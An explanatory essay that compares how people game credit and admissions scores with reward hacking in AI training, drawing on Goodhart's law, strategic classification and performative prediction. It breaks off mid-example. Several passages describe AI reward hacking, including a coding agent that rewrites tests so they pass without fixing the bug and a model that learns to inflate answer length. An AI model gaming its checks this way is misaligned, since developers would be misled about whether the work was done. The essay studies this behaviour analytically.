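# How people game algorithmic scores, and what this teaches about reward hacking in AI

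## What gaming a score and reward hacking have in common

Lenders, employers and public agencies score people with statistical models and use the scores to help decide who gets, for example, a loan or a job interview. People who know or guess how a score works can sometimes raise it without changing anything the lender or employer cares about. Computer scientists call this gaming. Similarly, AI developers train systems to earn a numerical reward, and a system sometimes earns it without doing what the developers wanted. This is called reward hacking.

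A bank might score loan applicants partly on how many credit cards they hold, because past customers with more cards repaid more often. An applicant who opens two more cards a month before applying raises her score without becoming more likely to repay. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to algorithms, uses extra credit cards to illustrate the same point. Similarly, a developer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a faulty program, and reward it when a set of automatic tests passes. The agent can earn the reward by rewriting the tests so that they pass, without fixing the fault. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the ways AI systems that use software tools exploit their rewards.

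The bank and the developer are both *designers*, because each sets the rule that decides what counts as success. Each cares about a *target*, which is repayment for the bank and a working program for the developer. Repayment lies years ahead, and nobody has time to check every program by hand, so each designer uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the credit score or the number of tests passed. The bank's model uses *features*, single items of data such as income or the number of cards. Gaming happens when the *scored person* changes features to raise the score without improving the target. If the applicant had paid off an old debt so that she could afford the new loan more easily, her score and her chance of repaying might both have gone up. That would be *improvement*, which can look just like gaming in the bank's data.

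The two cases differ in *optimisation pressure*, the amount of effort and number of attempts that go into finding a higher score. The applicant read a tip and opened two cards. An AI system in training produces many answers, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts it towards those that scored well. This process may find a loophole that no applicant would find in a lifetime.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas claimed

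Most people know the underlying idea as a slogan: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The "target" here is the number people aim at, called the proxy above. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this version in 1997, and it is much broader than what the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975.

Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, based his law on central banks' attempts to control the money supply. The banks had begun to set targets using statistical relationships in past data, and the relationships then broke down. In Goodhart's own account, which the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces, the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns were worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney he offered, as a joke, the law that "any observed statistical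 regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place at the time, not flukes in the data. Financial firms could invent new kinds of asset that did not appear in the old data.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about public statistics, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with noticing the problem before Goodhart. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in 1974 and published it in 1976. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of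 his cases was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. One could make roughly the same excuse for the coding agent. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate the damage to the process itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

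Economists had an older version of the worry. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this kind of worry into a precise objection. Forecasters of the time fitted equations to history, in effect

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance),

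where θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. They then put a new policy into the equation and read off the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions that people made under the old policy. If the policy changes, people decide differently, and θ changes with them.

Inflation was one of his examples. Firms that see the price of their product rise cannot tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Past data therefore show output rising with inflation. A government that keeps inflation permanently higher to get more output will not succeed, because firms come to expect the inflation and allow for it.

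Goodhart and Campbell reported a pattern, while Lucas derived one from the assumption that people do what is best for them under the rules they face. The mathematical work on gaming rests on the same assumption. Lucas also concluded that outsiders can forecast the response to a policy only when the policy is an announced rule that people understand. If he is right, anyone who relies on a secret score can't forecast how people will respond to it.

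### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between target and proxy collapse. It distinguishes four variants, whose different mechanisms the law's slogan lumps together. The paper's examples include wind speeds and school tests, but it is easy to imagine a lending case for each variant.

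The *regressional* variant can occur even if nobody does anything wrong. The proxy is the target plus noise, so selecting the highest proxy values also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a bank's score measures reliability with bell-shaped errors that vary as much as applicants' true reliability does. Applicants who score two points above average are then, on average, only one point above average in reliability, so a bank that takes top scores at face value will overestimate how reliable those applicants are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since the bank can use Bayes' rule to adjust high scores downward. This corrects the bank's forecast but doesn't help it tell lucky applicants from reliable ones, and in that sense Manheim and Garrabrant are right that every inexact measure has this problem.

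How much harm extra pressure does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, proxy = target + error. With bell-shaped errors, the law holds only in a very weak form, because a stricter cut-off still finds better borrowers, though not as much better as their scores suggest. If huge errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the target's), then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower target value. This might happen to a bank if clerks occasionally typed extra zeros into the income field. The highest scores would mostly be typing mistakes, and a bank that kept raising its cut-off would end up lending mostly to applicants whose incomes had been mistyped.

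The *extremal* variant occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in the old data. Suppose past customers had taken out between one and five loans, and those with more loans had repaid more reliably. A model that extends this trend gives its best score to someone with thirty loans, who may be borrowing from one lender to pay another. The model may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point; Manheim and Garrabrant allow for both. *Embedded Agency* says this variant is harder to foresee than the regressional one because the change comes suddenly as the system scales up.

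A designer can also break the link between a feature and the outcome it predicts by changing the feature, which is the *causal* variant. Suppose a bank notices that customers with savings accounts repay more often, so it opens an account with a small deposit for every applicant. Repayment doesn't improve, and because everybody now has an account, having one is no longer a sign of thrift and doesn't help the bank tell applicants apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a counterpart in AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length, and optimising against its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

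The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with different aims. For example, a loan broker might learn that a bank gives points for a high account balance on the day of application, and lend each client a few thousand pounds for a week. Hardly anyone had a reason to do this before the rule was known, so the bank could not have foreseen it from its data. The applicant with the new credit cards is another example of this variant.

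Causal and adversarial failures differ in who acts, which makes the comparison with AI difficult. An applicant is clearly a separate party from the score's designer. In AI training, the designer also runs the search, so much reward hacking might be extremal or causal failure with no adversary involved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and it warned that its results might not hold once models could.

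### Reward models and the definition of reward hacking

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system's way of choosing actions is its *policy*. Developers can easily write a rule to score a board game, but it is harder to write one for the helpfulness of an answer, so they train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers.

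Wang and colleagues describe the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give every answer a single number, in such a way that preferred answers tend to get higher ones. In the standard form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer that answer. The developers then train the main system to maximise

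reward model's score − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that counts. The number stands in for what people marked, and what people marked stands in for whether the answer was any good. Where a program can check the result, as with software tests or mathematics problems with known answers, developers can use the checker as the reward instead.

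Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking, for them, is the phenomenon in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. To make this exact they compare policies. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

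J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. For example, a robot might clean a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores one point and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores zero, although their true values are one and two. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan scores higher than another plan that is worth more, so the proxy is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

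Such safe omissions are rarer than the robot example might lead one to expect. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose among actions at random, in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. For any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward do exist. They acknowledge that their test is strict, because a proxy fails if any harmful change of policy is possible, whether or not training would produce it.

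The loan applicant's case does not quite fit this definition if the extra cards raise her score without changing her chance of repaying, because Skalse and colleagues require the true value to fall. But she could have spent the month paying down debt instead. If the cards raise her score more than paying down debt would, but only paying down debt makes her likelier to repay, then the score and the target rank the two choices in opposite orders, and the score is hackable.

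*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to the performance of a base policy. In its traffic example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, and a trained policy counts as hacking that proxy when the true reward is lower than under typical human driving. For a bank, the equivalent test would be whether applicants who adapt to the score repay less than they did before they knew about it. A looser definition is the most useful for comparison with lending, in which reward hacking means that an AI system obtains high reward in a way that fails to achieve the target.

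### Matching the parts

| Part | Lending | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The bank | The AI developer |
| Optimiser | The applicant, or a broker who helps her | The training procedure, and perhaps the trained system itself |
| Proxy | The credit score | The reward model's score, or tests passed |
| Target | Repayment | A correct answer or a working program |
| Cost of changing behaviour | The money, time and risk of moving a feature (the *manipulation cost*) | Computing time, and any penalty for drift from the reference model |

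Skalse and colleagues put the two problems side by side. They open with a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect bonus items, then mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look selective. Reward hacking is also a concern in AI systems that do research. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator that grades such a system's work as a proxy for true quality, and as the component most exposed to gaming.

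Still, the match is a hypothesis that needs testing against the evidence from lending, hiring and AI training. The row on cost looks the weakest, because an applicant pays for her new cards herself, whereas the developer sets the drift penalty. The optimisers are also very different, since an applicant is a person whom a bank can treat unfairly and a training procedure is not.

### From spam filters to strategic classification

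Research on the lending side grew out of spam filtering. Spammers reword blocked messages until they get through, so a filter trained on last month's spam becomes less effective. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between the filter and an adversary. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the early models as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer (2011) studied a game in which the designer commits to a rule first and the adversary then responds, which economists call a Stackelberg competition.

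Hardt and colleagues, in a 2016 conference paper, kept that order of play but did not assume that the two sides are opponents. A spammer gains only when the filter fails, but a good student and a college both gain when the college admits the student. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a decision rule, and a player called Contestant may then change his features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. *Strategic classification* is the task of learning a rule on the assumption that people will respond in this way. Their opening example is the number of books in a pupil's home, which is a good predictor of success at school until parents hear about it and buy books that nobody reads.

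## How a decision rule can anticipate the response of the people it scores

A college that expects parents to buy books no one reads can allow for this before it publishes its rule, for instance by requiring more books than it otherwise would. Hardt and colleagues modeled this situation as a game with exact payoffs for both sides, and most later research on gaming builds on their model.

### The best response

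Call the designer's published rule f, where f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts a person with features x and 0 if it rejects her. Each scored person moves from her original features x to whichever features x′ maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of getting from x to x′. This choice is her *best response*. Acceptance is worth 1, so she moves only if she can reach some accepted x′ for less than 1, and she then picks the cheapest. Otherwise she stays where she is. (Hardt and colleagues give rejection a value of −1 instead of 0, so acceptance is worth 2 in their own formulas.) The designer knows all this when choosing f, and wants f to sort as many people as possible correctly after they have moved.

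"Correctly" here means according to people's traits before they responded to the rule. The model treats every change as gaming rather than improvement, so a pupil whose parents buy a hundred books counts as no more able than before. It also assumes that the designer knows how much money or effort each change takes, and that the people being scored know the rule.

The difficulty of the designer's task depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues solve it for *separable* costs, which can be written as

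c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a number to every set of features. The cost of changing features is the increase in that number, or zero if the number falls. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. A spammer's costs can take the same form, since a message is worth less to him without the link to his malicious software.

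With costs like these, a complicated rule has no advantage over a simple one. Everyone who moves goes to the least costly features that the rule accepts, so a cut-off at that cost would let in the same people. The designer only has to find the right cut-off. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes a sample of people already known to be qualified or unqualified, works out who would end up accepted under each possible cut-off, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. They prove that, given enough examples, the result is very likely to come as close as the designer wants to the best accuracy that any rule could achieve against people who best respond. This works even if the true line between qualified and unqualified people is too intricate for any efficient algorithm to learn, because people's movements blur the fine detail.

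The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. If books were so cheap that every family could afford the largest collection on the list, any rule based on books would admit everyone or no one, and the algorithm could only pick the more accurate of the two.

Costs that are not separable are much harder to handle. Hardt and colleagues show that for costs that behave like distances, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, even when the designer knows exactly who is qualified. This means no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One can build any cost function on a finite population from separable pieces, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of pieces. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as intractable.

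### A bank with a threshold of 50 or 70

Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Applicants who start above 50 would repay, and the rest would not. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant and each extra point costs 0.05, so nobody will raise their score by more than 20 points.

If the bank ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 50, everyone who started at 30 or above gets in. A fifth of all applicants started between 30 and 50 and should not have got in, so the bank judges 80 per cent of applicants correctly. If it raises the threshold to 70, to offset the 20 points that people are willing to gain by gaming, only those who started at 50 or above get in, and the bank judges everybody correctly.

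Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 leaves total spending on extra points unchanged but shifts it to qualified people. Under the threshold of 50, the applicants who start between 30 and 50 spend an average of 0.5 each. Under the threshold of 70, the applicants who start between 50 and 70 spend the same amounts. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a similar example with a cut-off of 50, and points out that the people who must make the extra effort were fully qualified from the start and could have been identified as qualified then.

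Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost as the *social burden*, which is the least each qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. At a threshold of 70, 20 in every 50 qualified applicants have to buy points, at an average cost of 0.5 each, and the other 30 pay nothing. The social burden is therefore 20/50 × 0.5 = 0.2.

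| Threshold | Lowest starting score that gets in | Applicants judged correctly | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 70 | 50 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 80 | 60 | 90% | 0.45 |

Raising the cutoff from 50 to 60 removes half of the bank's mistakes and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it from 60 to 70 removes the other half but adds 0.15, because each further point affects more people. A bank that gave serious weight to the burden on applicants might stop short of 70. It has no reason to go above 70, because it would start to turn away qualified people and the burden would keep rising.

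A fixed threshold also treats nearly identical people very differently. With the threshold at 70, an applicant who started at 50.1 spends 0.995 and gets the loan, while one who started at 49.9 spends nothing and gets no loan. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that this happens with any fixed threshold that turns some people away, and propose drawing the threshold at random from a range instead. The difference in treatment is less unfair than it looks, at least in this example, because the first applicant gains only 0.005 after subtracting what she spent to raise her score.

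### Why accuracy costs qualified people money

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off in the bank example holds generally if costs meet three conditions. It must cost a person money to look more likely to be qualified, judging by her features, a bigger increase must cost more, and looking less likely to be qualified must be free.

Under this assumption, any rule works like a threshold on the apparent chance that a person is qualified, because people who change their features go to the easiest point to reach that the rule accepts. If nobody could change their features, the most accurate threshold would be 50 per cent. Once people can, a lower threshold would only let in more people who are probably unqualified, so the designer can gain accuracy only by raising it. But a higher threshold makes acceptance harder for some qualified people and easier for no one. Any rule more accurate than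 the one that ignores gaming therefore increases the social burden, and the most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should often settle for a rule between strict and lax. They give the example of an aid organisation that uses a model to find disaster victims. The people it most wants to reach may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would be cruel, while a lax one would waste scarce supplies on people who game it. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually where people need time to learn how a rule works. Self-published romance authors, for example, learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by swapping tips in private chat groups.

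The assumption about costs is quite restrictive, since it lets the designer choose only how strict to be. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that some features are often easier to change than others. A student can pay for a course that raises her score on the SAT, the American college admission test, but she can't change last year's grades. In their model, people change the features that raise their score most for the effort required. A college that knew this could rely more on grades and less on the test, and might sometimes become more accurate without placing a greater burden on good students, a case that Milli and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

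### When one group pays more for each point

Now suppose that half of the bank's applicants belong to a second group, for whom each extra point costs 0.10, perhaps because they have less spare time or nobody to advise them. They will raise their scores by at most 10 points. If the threshold is 70, they get in only if they started at 60 or above, so the bank rejects qualified members who started between 50 and 60. The second group's social burden is 0.4, twice that of the first. Milli and colleagues count what acceptance would cost every qualified person, so this figure includes the rejected members, who don't try because getting in would cost them between 1 and 2.

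They call the difference between two groups' burdens the *social gap*, and prove that it never shrinks when the designer raises the threshold. In the example it is 0.05 at a threshold of 60 and 0.2 at 70. Even when each point is equally hard for both groups to gain, there is a gap if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores, because they need more points. One of their examples is a hiring model that counts grammatical errors in applications. Errors may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant writing in her second language makes them too.

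Milli and colleagues also analyzed 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates, and a higher requirement would have widened the gap between the two groups' burdens at every cost per point they tried. The study used real scores and repayments but assumed the costs, so it shows which group a stricter rule would hurt more but not how much anyone actually spends.

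Hu and colleagues study a designer that must use the same rule for everyone, as is often required when group membership is a legally protected attribute, even though one group can raise its scores more easily than the other. In the bank example, a threshold of 70 is perfect for the first group and a threshold of 60 is perfect for the second. At 60, the bank wrongly accepts first-group applicants who started between 40 and 50. At 65, it wrongly accepts first-group applicants who started between 45 and 50, and wrongly rejects second-group applicants who started between 50 and 55. Hu and colleagues prove that a designer that wants to minimise mistakes always chooses one of the two perfect thresholds or one between them, whatever weight it gives to each kind of mistake. Every mistake then either favours someone in the group that can raise its scores more easily or harms someone in the other group.

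With any threshold between 60 and 70, the bank misjudges 5 per cent of all applicants. If it only counts mistakes, it has no reason to prefer the threshold that is better for the second group. This is true only if every point is equally hard to gain. For evenly spread scores and two groups of equal size, Hu and colleagues show that the designer prefers the strictest threshold in the range if points become harder to gain as scores rise, and the most lenient if they become easier.

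If the bank pays part of the second group's costs, its decisions can become more accurate while both groups end up worse off. Suppose it had settled on a threshold of 60 and now offers to pay half. Second-group applicants then pay 0.05 per point like everyone else, so the bank can raise the threshold to 70 and judge everybody correctly. But a second-group applicant who started at 55 used to pay 0.50 for five points, and now pays 0.75 for fifteen. The second group's social burden rises from 0.1 to 0.2. First-group applicants also lose, since they face a higher threshold and get no help.

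Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can have this effect. In their example, the designer pays about 44 per cent of the second group's costs and raises its threshold so far that it begins to reject some qualified members of that group, and only the designer gains. They note that a conscientious designer can avoid this by keeping its old rule when it introduces the subsidy. They also describe cases in which the designer and both groups would be better off if nobody could change any features. The bank's first group is nearly such a case. With the threshold at 70, the bank accepts the same people as it would if scores could not change, and the only difference is that some of them have paid to raise their scores.

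### Training a model on the responses it will cause

Working out everyone's response by hand is easy with one score and a known price per point. Real models use many features, and Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, designed a training method for them. Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on past data. Their method first moves every person in the past data to her best response to the current model, and then counts the mistakes. In simplified form, it minimises

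the sum over all past people of loss(f, best response of x to f, y),

where y records whether the person really was qualified, and the loss is a measure of how badly f misjudges her. They call this *strategic empirical risk minimisation*. The model f appears twice, because it determines where people go as well as how it judges them when they get there.

Best responses are difficult to account for in training, which normally proceeds in small steps. A computer calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Calculus gives no useful guidance when people's responses jump instead of changing gradually. For example, if the bank moved its threshold from 70 to 70.1, an applicant who started at 50.05 would give up entirely, and one who started at 40 would not react at all.

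Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the sudden switch from rejection to acceptance with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a simulated applicant gains a little from getting closer to the acceptance threshold. They then approximate her decision by a series of simpler problems, each with a single peak. Existing software can solve these problems and calculate how the solution changes with the model's weights, so each training step accounts for how people would react to the new weights.

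They tested the method on data about spammers on a social network, which Hardt and colleagues had also used. Half of the cases were spam, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. An ordinary model was right 81 per cent of the time if nobody gamed it, and about 54 per cent if people did. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which requires separable costs, was right about 69 per cent of the time when the true costs were almost separable, but its accuracy fell quickly to 50 per cent as they became less so. The new method was about 80 per cent accurate over most of the range of costs. It was also roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary model at predicting which firms would go bankrupt, when firms could change only their most recent figures.

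These experiments used simulated people who followed the best-response formula that the method relies on. The spam result therefore shows that a designer who knows how hard it is for people to change their features can recover nearly all the lost accuracy, but it is not evidence that real spammers follow this formula.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested what happens when the designer is wrong about costs. In one artificial data set, a model trained on a bad estimate of the costs was right 74 per cent of the time, and preparing for the worst case within a range of possible costs raised this to 91 per cent. In another, people could change their features only in certain combinations. A model that ignored gaming was right 89 per cent of the time, but one that assumed people could change their features freely was right only 52 per cent of the time, because it discarded useful information to guard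 against changes that nobody could make. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when the designer estimated from the data which combinations were possible. A bank that does not know how its applicants can change their features may therefore do better to ignore gaming than to guess.

The same method can take applicants' interests into account. Levanon and Rosenfeld added a penalty for social burden to the training objective and tested it on data about credit-card defaults. A mild penalty greatly reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem, because making the most accurate rule slightly more lenient may reduce the burden noticeably while hardly changing accuracy. With several features, there may also be many rules that are about equally accurate but place different burdens on people.

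The approach is limited to models whose score is a weighted sum of the features people can change, although the score may depend on other features in more complicated ways. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) extends the approach to models without this restriction. The paper describes strategic empirical risk minimisation as the most common way of dealing with gaming in this field.

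### Do people really best respond?

All of these results assume that people know the rule and calculate perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this is a poor basis for the theory. Some of the model's predictions are easy to check. If the bank's threshold is 70, everyone who started between 50 and 70 should end up at exactly 70. A chart of final scores would show a fifth of all applicants at the threshold and nobody in the 20 points below it.

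Real scores rarely show this pattern. Jagadeesan and colleagues find no jump at 620 in a set of American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required that score for their best rates. Yelp, a review website, rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, so owners just below a rounding point have a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump there either. Scores on New York's school-leaving exams did jump at the pass mark, but teachers caused this while grading, by raising marks that fell just short. The jump disappeared after the authorities reformed grading in 2012.

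The credit scores are the weakest of these examples. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use different cut-offs and consider other information, so applicants may have had no single cut-off to aim for. The exams are more informative, because the same test produced a jump when teachers controlled the marks and none when only the pupils' own efforts mattered. The teachers knew the pass mark and could add exactly the points needed. A pupil who studies harder cannot choose to score exactly 65, and a borrower who pays off a card does not know exactly how it will affect her score. The best-response model may therefore describe people well when they can set a number directly, such as by inventing an income on a form, but poorly when they can only influence it.

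Making it harder for some people than others to change their scores does not repair the model, because the difficulty affects whether a person moves, but everyone who moves still stops at the threshold. Allowing people to be slightly careless removes the pile-up there, but those who move still never stop short of the threshold, so the empty stretch below it remains.

A wrong assumption about behaviour can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose that 60 per cent of the bank's applicants never try to change their scores, and the rest best respond at 0.05 per point. If the bank assumes that everyone best responds, it sets the threshold at 70 and rejects the qualified non-gamers who score between 50 and 70, who are 12 per cent of all applicants. If it ignores gaming and keeps the threshold at 50, its only errors are accepting the gamers who started between 30 and 50, who are 8 per cent. The stricter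 rule is less accurate and also imposes a social burden of 0.2, compared with none at 50.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general result for rules that apply a threshold to a single score. They consider all models of behaviour in which people never put more into raising their score than acceptance is worth to them, and never do worse when the threshold falls. Under mild further conditions, a designer who assumes perfect best responses sets a threshold at least as high as under any of the other models, and so imposes at least as large a social burden. They argue on moral grounds that a designer with several plausible models should not pick the one that is hardest on the people being scored. Assuming perfect best responses can also make repeated retraining unstable, because if even a small share of people never respond, the threshold can swing back and forth instead of settling.

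In their alternative, the *noisy response* model, each person best responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average out to zero. If the real threshold is 70, one applicant might believe it is 66, buy points up to 66 and be rejected. Another might aim for 75 and waste money on five extra points. Final scores then form a smooth curve without a pile-up or an empty stretch, and the best threshold is lower than under perfect best responses. As the errors shrink to zero, the model becomes the original one. A designer can estimate the size of the errors and the costs by studying individuals before using any rule.

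However, people's errors may not average out to zero. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a family member who was applying to college. An AI system would predict whether the college would admit the applicant, and participants saw an accurate chart of how much weight it gave to each part of the application. They had ten hours of preparation to divide between two or four parts, such as the CV, the cover letter and an interview. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added five points, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added one.

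| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants | Found the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

Most of the mistakes went in the same direction, which noise that averages out to zero would not produce. With four unequal weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview, which mattered most, and none on the applicant's LinkedIn profile. On average, participants spent about four hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent some time on the profile. They behaved as if the weights were more equal than the chart showed.

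The study concerned an imaginary applicant and took participants about five and a half minutes. People applying for a mortgage have more at stake and more time, and they may hire a broker who knows the rule well, so real applicants may do better. But participants saw the exact weights, an important advantage that lenders and employers seldom give applicants.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that when people are bad at gaming a decision rule, its designer can gain or lose, depending on who makes the mistakes. The designer gains if the people who misjudge the rule and fall short are mostly unqualified, but loses if they are mostly qualified people who needed a few more points to get over a raised threshold. In the second case, the designer can be worse off than it would be with perfect gamers, even if it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule as well as it can.

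People may also copy what worked for someone else without calculating anything. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model lending this way, using mathematics that biologists developed to study evolution. Lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict. Unqualified applicants can fake their information or, with more effort, improve their finances. Qualified applicants can make an extra effort or leave their applications as they are. Among both lenders and applicants, strategies that do better than average become more common. They find that lenders still tend to become strict, and that applicants then need a lot of effort to satisfy them. The pressure towards strict rules therefore does not depend on applicants being perfectly rational, although Jagadeesan and colleagues are right that assuming they are makes the calculated best rule too strict.

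Imitation may reduce some of the effects of gaming. Couto and colleagues cite earlier work by Barsotti and others in which classification suffered less the more people relied on copying. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) finds, in a numerical example with two unequal groups, that a designer can discourage manipulation and make its decisions much fairer by changing the weights in its objective, with only a slight loss of utility.

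In Couto and colleagues' model, social costs also fall if lenders get better at detecting fake information, or if they tell rejected applicants what to change to succeed. Retraining their models faster does not always help lenders, because it can lead to a state where most unqualified applicants game the system.

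## What happens when a model is retrained on behaviour it caused

A designer can retrain a rule by using it for a while, collecting new data and fitting it again, instead of working out in advance how people will respond. Retraining may not reach the best rule.

Suppose the bank from the previous section retrains. Only applicants who start above 50 would repay, and each can gain up to 20 points. With the threshold at 50, everyone who started between 30 and 50 moves to 50 and later defaults. The bank notices and raises the threshold by one point. Applicants who started between 31 and 51 now move to 51, most of them default too, and the bank raises the threshold again. It stops after ten rounds, at 60, because half of the people who move to the threshold are now good borrowers, and turning them all away would not reduce the number of mistakes. The bank now judges 90 per cent of applicants correctly,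 and no other threshold would do better on its data. If it had allowed for gaming from the start, it would have chosen 70 and judged everybody correctly.

The threshold of 60 is *performatively stable*, which means it best fits the data that its own use produces. The threshold of 70 is *performatively optimal*, because no other threshold does better once people have responded to it. In this example every threshold from 60 to 70 is stable, but a bank that starts too low stops at the first stable one it reaches.

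### The distribution map

These terms come from *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a source that the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it gives to each feature, and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using it. The *distribution map* is the function that takes each θ to its D(θ). A model's *performative risk* is then

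PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A stable model is only guaranteed to perform best on the data that its own deployment produced, and deploying a different model would have produced different data.

Strategic classification is a special case. Here, D(θ) is the distribution that results when every applicant replaces her original features with her best response to the model and her outcome stays the same. The optimal model is then the rule that a designer who anticipates gaming is looking for.

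Performative prediction also covers cases in which nobody is gaming the model. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Drivers who follow a navigation app to an empty road fill it up. In these cases, the theory only has to assume a limit on how much the data shift when the model changes. It doesn't have to describe people's motives or how hard it is for them to change their behaviour.

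### A stable model that is not optimal

Suppose a video site has to decide how heavily to promote cooking videos. Call the amount of promotion θ, and let the site's loss be

θ²/2 − θz,

where θ²/2 is the cost of promotion, z is viewers' interest and θz is what the site earns. If interest were fixed, the site would do best by setting θ equal to average interest. But promotion also creates interest, so let the average of z be 1 + θ/4.

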